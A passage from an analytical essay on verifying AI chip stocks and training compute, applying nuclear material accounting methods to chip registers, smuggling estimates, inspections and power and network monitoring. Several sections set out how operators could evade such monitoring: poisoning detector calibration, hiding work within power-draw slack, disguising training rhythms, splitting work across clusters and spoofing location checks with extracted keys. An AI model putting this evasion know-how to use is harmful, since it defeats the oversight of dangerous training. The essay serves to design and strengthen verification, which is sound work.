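| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million (first estimate) | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The two Nvidia errors largely cancel, leaving the total only 2% too low. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Epoch AI's record of changes, its staff raised their price assumptions slightly after they fixed a programming mistake in the Nvidia model and found that it gave more Hopper chips than the company had disclosed.

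An error in the price is systematic because it affects the count of every chip sold at that price. Epoch AI estimated Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which equals 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000. A useful cross-check therefore has to avoid prices. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes one that calculates how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the estimated chips would have used and compares this with the industry's supply.

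Dates and definitions cause errors too. The Chinese company Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. An analyst who added production to the stock but counted only chips in customers' hands would find about 10,000 missing, although they were probably in a warehouse. The cut-off date matters more as output grows. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about 150,000 a week. If seller and buyer closed their books a week apart, their figures could differ by that much even if no chips were missing.

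Nvidia's chief executive gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Anyone who took this as the number of chips would overcount by a factor of two. Mistaking one model for another doesn't change the number of chips counted, but it causes errors in checking any limit expressed in computing power. A state could exploit this by replacing an H100 with an older chip and copying the label.

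### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip is part of the loss that the balance should reveal in the country it leaves. In the country that receives it, the chip is an unrecorded import. If inspectors there later count it, it appears as a gain and can offset a real loss.

Estimates of chip smuggling to China span wide ranges. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The median is equivalent to 660,000 H100s in computing power. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method, including its range for the number of dealers in 2024.

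Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That fits Epoch AI's figure that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but the same chips would make up roughly a third of China's.

Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. The known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25%. The two ends of that range imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. Because a single detection rate scales up all the known cases, the error is systematic, and more reports of the same quality would not reduce it much.

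Counting actual machines can give a much clearer result. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000, or 37% of the imports, are unaccounted for, which is more than any plausible counting error could explain. The chips could still be in storage, in transit or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

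Customs records can show a shipper/receiver difference between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $40,000 per chip, the difference would buy 80,000 chips. But the records give dollar values rather than chip counts, and the same gap would appear if Malaysia classified the goods differently or recorded them under another destination. If both customs services recorded serial numbers, they could match individual chips.

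### Chips older than the register

Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in use. If a country starts a register and leaves out 50,000 of these chips, the missing chips are absent from both the opening and the closing stock, so the error cancels and the balance is zero. A zero balance does not show that the register was complete when it began.

These chips can also hide a later loss. If owners register 10,000 old chips during the year and the registrar simply adds them to the stock, they will offset the removal of 10,000 others. The registrar should enter late registrations as a separate kind of receipt, as plutonium accountants do with shipper/receiver differences.

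Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They describe the 20.2 million as a number of chips, but Epoch AI's own total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents, so the figures probably measure computing power. Either way, the million left over is about a hundred times the loss in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment nobody can rule out hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

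Scher and colleagues propose finding old chips by requiring owners to declare them and checking the declarations against several years of sales records. They expect to register groups of 10,000 or more on the first day, groups of 1,000 by day 10 and groups of 100 by day 100. Groups of 16 would take until the second year, and some chips would never be registered. The problem should shrink over time, because if the world's cumulative stock kept doubling every year, chips from before the register would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. However, the number in hidden sites would fall only as those chips wore out.

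### A market estimate compared with an inspected register

An outside analyst needs a closing stock that does not depend on the other terms in the balance. Published stock figures are mostly cumulative sales, so using one as the closing stock would put the same numbers on both sides, and the balance would close even if chips were missing. An independent count has to come from the data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue hold only 15% of the world's chips.

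Two estimates of China's computing power show how hard an independent check is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares them. An analyst reached the first, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, by adding up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented foreign computers. The second, 2.8 million, is based on how much work Chinese AI companies do. The estimates differ by only 4%, but the person who made the second already knew the first and admits that the second method involves more guesswork, so the true error could be much larger.

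The next table gives an error budget for the example. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median, a standard deviation of roughly 25%. The table uses this figure for the stock. It generously assumes that the opening and closing counts share the same error, so the 25% applies only to the difference between them. The 10% for production is close to Epoch AI's errors for the two Nvidia generations, and the 20% for exports is a guess.

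| Term | Chips | Error | σ | Main type of error | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in stock | 160,000 | 25% | 40,000 | Systematic | Serial numbers, checked on site or by location |
| Production and imports | 300,000 | 10% | 30,000 | Systematic | Serial numbers read at the final test and at customs |
| Exports | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | Systematic | Confirmation of each number by the receiver |
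| Retirements | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 | Systematic | A disposal record for each number |
| Combined | | | 51,000 | | |

With a σ of 51,000, the analyst has a 7% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A loss would have to reach about 168,000 chips for the analyst to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the errors in the opening and closing stock were independent instead, σMUF would be 384,000 and the detectable loss would exceed the entire opening stock. Market data can therefore be used to estimate roughly how many chips a country has, but not to determine whether 1% of them went missing last year.

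Isolated mistakes in a register hardly affect the total. If clerks duplicate or omit one entry in a thousand at random, the 1.44 million entries for opening stock, receipts, exports and retirements contain about 1,440 mistakes, but their net effect has a σ of only 38 chips. A mistake that affects a whole group of entries is more serious. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a residual category, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A program could have found such a double entry in a register of serial numbers by searching for duplicates.

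### Checking the register by sampling

A register still contains only what operators have entered. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. They do not need a large sample to detect a large loss. The formula for empty plutonium cans gives the number of chips to check, out of a million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

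| Chips missing | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 16 | 171,000 |

Innocent mistakes raise these numbers. If one registered chip in a thousand is in the wrong rack or away for repair, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one such chip, so inspectors could not raise an alarm over every missing chip. They could instead check 575 chips and raise an alarm if three or more were missing. This would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and still detect the loss of 10,000 chips with 95% probability.

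The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes an American indictment that accuses three people of using fake equipment to deceive an inspector, and *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites court records that describe relabelled goods. An inspector who reads only the label on the case cannot tell whether the chip inside is genuine. A better test is to have the chip respond to a challenge using a secret key stored inside it.

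The timing of inspections also matters. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the ways to secure exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the owner can move things before the inspector arrives. The objection is sound, because an owner with two sites and enough warning could show the same chips at both unless inspectors visit the sites on the same day or compare serial numbers.

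### Location checks

A location check uses a signal instead of a visit. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

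Unlike sampling, this method can cover every chip. Its random error is too small to matter when identifying which country a chip is in, but a shared failure is a serious risk. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can make another device answer in its place, and they doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state. If one extraction method worked on every chip of a model, all 10,000 missing chips could appear to be in their home country, and more frequent signals would not help.

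Some chips that haven't been stolen will also fail to answer. If 2% of the million are switched off or under repair, that adds 20,000 silent chips, twice the number stolen. Inspectors can still narrow their search to the silent chips. If 10,000 of the 30,000 silent chips were stolen and inspectors asked the owners to produce eight chosen at random, the chance that none of the eight was stolen would be only 4%.

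People disagree about whether manufacturers can provide the technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November 2026 as part of the yearly defence act.

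The draft would accept inspections, location signals or a statement by the company. Inspections and location signals give the government a count that does not depend on the owner's word, as long as the chips' keys are safe. A company's statement only repeats the owner's figure, so if the owner has sold 10,000 chips to a smuggler and left them in the register, the balance will still be zero.

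## An error budget for measuring computing work

A complete register of chips shows only where they are, but some rules concern what they do. A US executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). No treaty has adopted that figure as a significant quantity, and it is only an illustration here. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one), a rule that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10²⁶ operations.

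Nobody can count operations one by one from outside. An inspector has to estimate the total, much as a plant operator calculates plutonium from a volume and a concentration. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, would have cloud providers calculate it for each customer:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it actually achieves. The inspector then subtracts the work that the operator has declared:

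unexplained operations = operations performed − operations declared

Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. It requires checking both quantities, because an operator can hide work by understating the total or overstating the declared part.

### The error in each factor

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. If 100,000 of them run all year at 40% utilisation, they perform 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. The errors combine in the same way as those for a tank of plutonium solution. The percentages in this budget are assumptions:

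| Factor | Value | Relative error | Error in the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion per second | 1% | 0.12 × 10²⁶ |
| Time | One year | 0.5% | 0.06 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 10% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Combined | | 10.1% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

By the 3.29σ rule, the smallest loss the inspector would detect with 95% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate, is about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The chance of detecting 10²⁶ missing operations is only 20%. To raise it to 95%, the inspector would have to reduce the combined error to 2.4%. The first three factors account for part of that error, which leaves 2.2% for utilisation. Utilisation is 40%, so the inspector would have to know it to within 0.9 percentage points, assuming the declared work is known exactly.

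Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement can also set its threshold in operations per second. An inspector could check such a limit without knowing utilisation, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed. But the limit would have to be low, because about 3,200 H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. It would also apply to chips doing permitted work.

### Why utilisation errors do not average out

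Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the program. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for training on H100s. The Beam report gives 21% for newer chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about 20% across training jobs on a group of large clusters at Nvidia.

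If the 100,000 chips run 400 equal jobs in a year, independent errors of 10% in the estimates for each job lead to an error of only 0.5% in the total. But if every estimate is wrong by 10% in the same direction because they all use the same wrong formula, the total is also wrong by 10%.

Pedersen and colleagues describe such a formula. The training software on a job with 288 chips reported 54% utilisation, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The model compressed its data to a quarter of the usual width before most of the arithmetic, but the software calculated the work at full width, overstating the operations about threefold. The same error would recur at every step of every job with that design. In the 48 jobs on 16 chips, the two measurements also differed consistently, by an average of 12.2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

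Definitions can also cause systematic errors. The Beam developers measured 21% utilization when training was running steadily, but 18% once they included the slow steps after restarts. Applying the first figure to the whole run would overstate the work by 17%. *Deep Ignorance* gives its training speed as 56% of the advertised peak, or 70% of the highest speed others have achieved in practice. Multiplying the advertised peak by 70% would make the total about a quarter too high. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the best measured speed was 90% of the advertised peak on one supercomputer's chips and 65% on another's, so no single correction works for every chip.

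### What the declared work should have taken

Developers usually declare the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires. Chips often perform more, because recalculating an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a developer declares 10²⁵ operations but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Recalculation affects an inspector's estimate of the operations that the hardware performed. If the rules allow 50% extra work for recalculation, an operator who recalculates nothing can use the allowance to hide a third of the year's total, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of performed to required operations, and acknowledge that forbidding recalculation altogether would make training substantially less efficient.

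Alternatively, the inspector could count chip-hours and calculate how many the declared work should have taken at an assumed utilisation. If the assumption is 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the declared work fills only four fifths of the year, leaving enough time for 3 × 10²⁶ hidden operations. If an honest operator achieves only 20%, half of its chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help operators reach it. Helping operators reduces false alarms, but it also means giving technical assistance to a rival state.

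### Operators' logs and on-chip records

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already record which customer used which chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total twice a year. Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, it could use a default value. If the default were 40% and a customer achieved 50%, the customer would have done 25% more work than the provider reported.

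According to the news site PPC Land, European Commission guidelines allow a similar error, of up to 30%, in developers' estimates of training operations. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model belongs in a regulated category. But if the standard deviation of the cluster's total were 30%, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about equal to a year's work.

Logs also depend on the operator honestly reporting what the work was. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer who reports that 80% of a data centre's work is inference (running finished models) when the whole site is training a new model.

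Counters on the chip are more precise. Pedersen and colleagues calculate utilisation by multiplying the share of clock cycles spent on matrix arithmetic by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. In one heavy test, an H100 slowed down to limit power and heat, averaging 1,352 MHz, or 74% of its 1,830 MHz maximum. If a chip running at that speed spends 54% of its cycles on matrix arithmetic, its utilisation is 0.54 × 0.74 = 40%.

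In tests with 500 known 16-bit calculations on an H100, this estimate differed from the true utilisation by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Most of the error came from zeros that the chip adds to fill out blocks of data, and correcting for them reduced the average error to 0.06 points. At 40% utilisation, the uncorrected error is 4.8% of the total, about twice the allowance, and the corrected error is 0.15%. The correction requires knowing the size of every calculation, which is harder on real jobs. Across 608 training jobs, the counters and the software differed by an average of 6.2 points, though Pedersen and colleagues traced the largest gaps they investigated to the software.

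These results come from operators who wanted accurate figures. Kimpson and colleagues object that an inspector would be reading a chip the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant readouts needed to trust it do not yet exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue a receipt for each piece of work. An auditor could trace the receipts from a finished model back to its random starting point and add them up, counting shared work only once. The total would also have to include relevant work done elsewhere, because a developer could otherwise generate training data on unmonitored chips and bring it in as ordinary text.

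### How much a power meter can exclude

Every operation uses energy, which an inspector can measure with a meter outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much hidden work an inspector could not rule out even if the meter's readings were perfect. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, they found that an operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values switch more transistors than others.

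An operator can exploit this range by running the declared work on cheap values and spending the saved energy on hidden work. The hidden work, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, can be at most

declared utilisation × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26

The 0.51 picojoules is the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation, an 8-bit one, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty in the chip's idle power. At 40% utilisation the energy limit is 0.85 + 0.26 = 1.11, which can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The hidden work must also fit into the unused 60% of machine time, but at double speed that time has room for 1.2, so the lower energy limit applies.

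The next table gives the limit at the utilisation that suits the cheater best. Each row adds a condition to those above it. The last column applies the results to the 100,000 H100s, assuming they behave like A100s.

| What the inspector knows besides the power draw | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
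| Its energy cost, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| That hidden work costs at least as much as two tested language-model layers | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| That the chips were never cold | 0.059 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

Even if every condition were met, the meter could not rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations. Measuring for longer would not help, because the limit comes from the operator's freedom of choice, not from noise. For the second row, the inspector must also know the clock speed, which nobody can yet observe reliably from outside. Without that knowledge, the limit stays close to 1.

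These are upper limits, and it may be that no single program can reach them. But Kimpson and colleagues built one that hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could. They also calculate that the limit in the first row would fall to 0.66 if hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, which they consider likely for training a leading model. That assumption is less convincing for newer chips, because Pedersen and colleagues describe a large training run at Nvidia that mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers.

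### Recognising training from its power pattern

Power draw is much better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work on a single H200, using five-second recordings of the current.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. But adding 18 periods of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold reduced the detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and the monitor raised no false alarms that might have exposed the problem. A state that did a little training while inspectors calibrated their equipment could therefore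 train undetected afterwards, just as small thefts during a plant's trial period would raise the thresholds for later balances.

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and a meter for a whole data centre relies on this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, at a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day.

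That disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the penalty is similar at large scale, hiding a run that would normally take 10²⁶ operations would take at least 1.9 × 10²⁶, which is easier to detect in the balance. None of these detectors counts operations, but an inspector could use one to find the hours of undeclared training and multiply them by the cluster's capacity to get an upper limit on the operations used.

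### Network traffic and repeated samples

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data, and an inspector can record it with a device on the cables between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for this that both sides could trust. The records would be raw evidence for later checks of what the cluster did. The design is schematic, and the paper doesn't state how accurately the number of operations could be estimated from the records.

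Inspectors can use such records to rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. Suppose an operator invents 8% of its declared work to conceal 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors divide the declared work into equal pieces and rerun 36 chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one invented piece.

Rerunning an honest computation may not reproduce its result exactly, because small rounding differences can change a model's output. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical comparison that allows for this and reliably detects a wrongly configured model using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. But a correct result does not prove that the operator did as much work as it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could submit the same job several times, pad its program with calculations it never runs, or predict a model's answers with a method that takes less computing. Each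 trick overstates the work done, which has the same effect as overstating the plutonium in a waste drum.

### No closing inventory

Unused computing capacity cannot be stored, so a monthly balance of computing work has no opening or closing inventory. It therefore avoids the inventory errors that push consecutive plutonium balances in opposite directions. A constant error in utilisation would still produce the same apparent loss every month.

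The lack of an inventory makes alarms harder to resolve. At Tokai, workers could open the glove boxes and recover the missing plutonium. Investigators can't recover past computing operations and measure them again, so they have to rely on records made at the time or find what the work produced. A trained model can be hard to find because it is a file that its owner can copy to a drive and take away.

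### Formats, chip types and better algorithms

Adding up operations in different number formats requires conversion factors, much as inspectors convert a mass of uranium into its uranium-235 content. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit format. If half of a job's operations are in each format, the 16-bit half takes twice as long, so the effective peak speed is 1/(0.5/989 + 0.5/1,978) = 1,319 trillion operations a second. A simple average of the two speeds would be 12% too high.

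Total processing performance, a measure from US export controls, multiplies speed by the number of bits, so it counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. This ratio is a convention, because how much an 8-bit operation contributes to training relative to a 16-bit one depends on the method, whereas a kilogram of uranium-235 contains the same number of atoms in any compound. Newer chips also need a conversion factor, since a GB200's peak of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second is 2.5 times that of an H100.

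The amount that matters also changes over time. Baker writes that a threshold should ideally be updated as more efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous models. If the computing needed halved every year, the illustrative 10²⁶ would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. To detect a loss of that size in the same cluster, an inspector would have to reduce the error from 2.4% to 0.3%. The 8 kg figure for plutonium has critics, but it has not needed regular revision to keep up with better bomb designs.

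### Work spread over sites and months

An operator can also spread hidden work over time, like a state that takes a little plutonium every month. Checking the yearly total is still the best defence against the worst such pattern, so the operator gains little by spreading work over time within one cluster and much more by using several clusters.

Suppose ten clusters like the one in the example each hide 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors achieve the 2.4% error at every site. A test of one site would almost never detect the hidden work. Testing the ten totals together gives a 27% chance of detection if the errors are independent, and 10% if all the estimates share the same utilisation error. If one cluster did all the hidden work, a test of that cluster would have a 95% chance of detecting it.

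Avellar and Grunewald expect customers to evade limits by splitting work among cloud providers, and suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Inspectors can also look for traffic between distant sites that are training one model, because the sites have to exchange results as they go. Plutonium stolen from ten plants, by contrast, only has to be brought together eventually.

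### The case for the comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call the comparison between uranium enrichment and AI training suggestive. Both need expensive facilities, both have peaceful and harmful uses, and both use inputs whose quality people can measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to produce, and that large data centres are as visible as nuclear plants.

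*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, because computing determines what a model can do much as the quantity of fissile material determines a weapon's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95% between training computation and scores on standard tests. This correlation supports monitoring the largest users of computing, but it does not establish a fixed threshold comparable to 8 kg of plutonium, since a better algorithm can achieve the same score with less computing.

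Baker's argument depends less on physical similarity. Inspectors in both fields have to check a whole country's stock of a dual-use item without exposing secrets, and Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, this would be no harder for AI than what nuclear inspectors have already managed.

### Where the comparison misleads

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts many of these parallels but points out that nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, whereas a chip emits nothing distinctive. The *Fingerprinting* paper stresses that computing has many more ordinary uses than fissile material. An unexplained 8 kg of plutonium is alarming wherever it is, while 10²⁶ unexplained operations might be badly recorded video processing. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not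 need exceptional amounts of computing, in which case no plausible improvement in the balance would reveal them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, replies that such criticisms overlook how researchers use the comparison. Many of those uses do not require the two technologies to be alike, and a difference can be instructive. For example, computing work has no closing inventory, so the meters and records have to be in place before the work begins.
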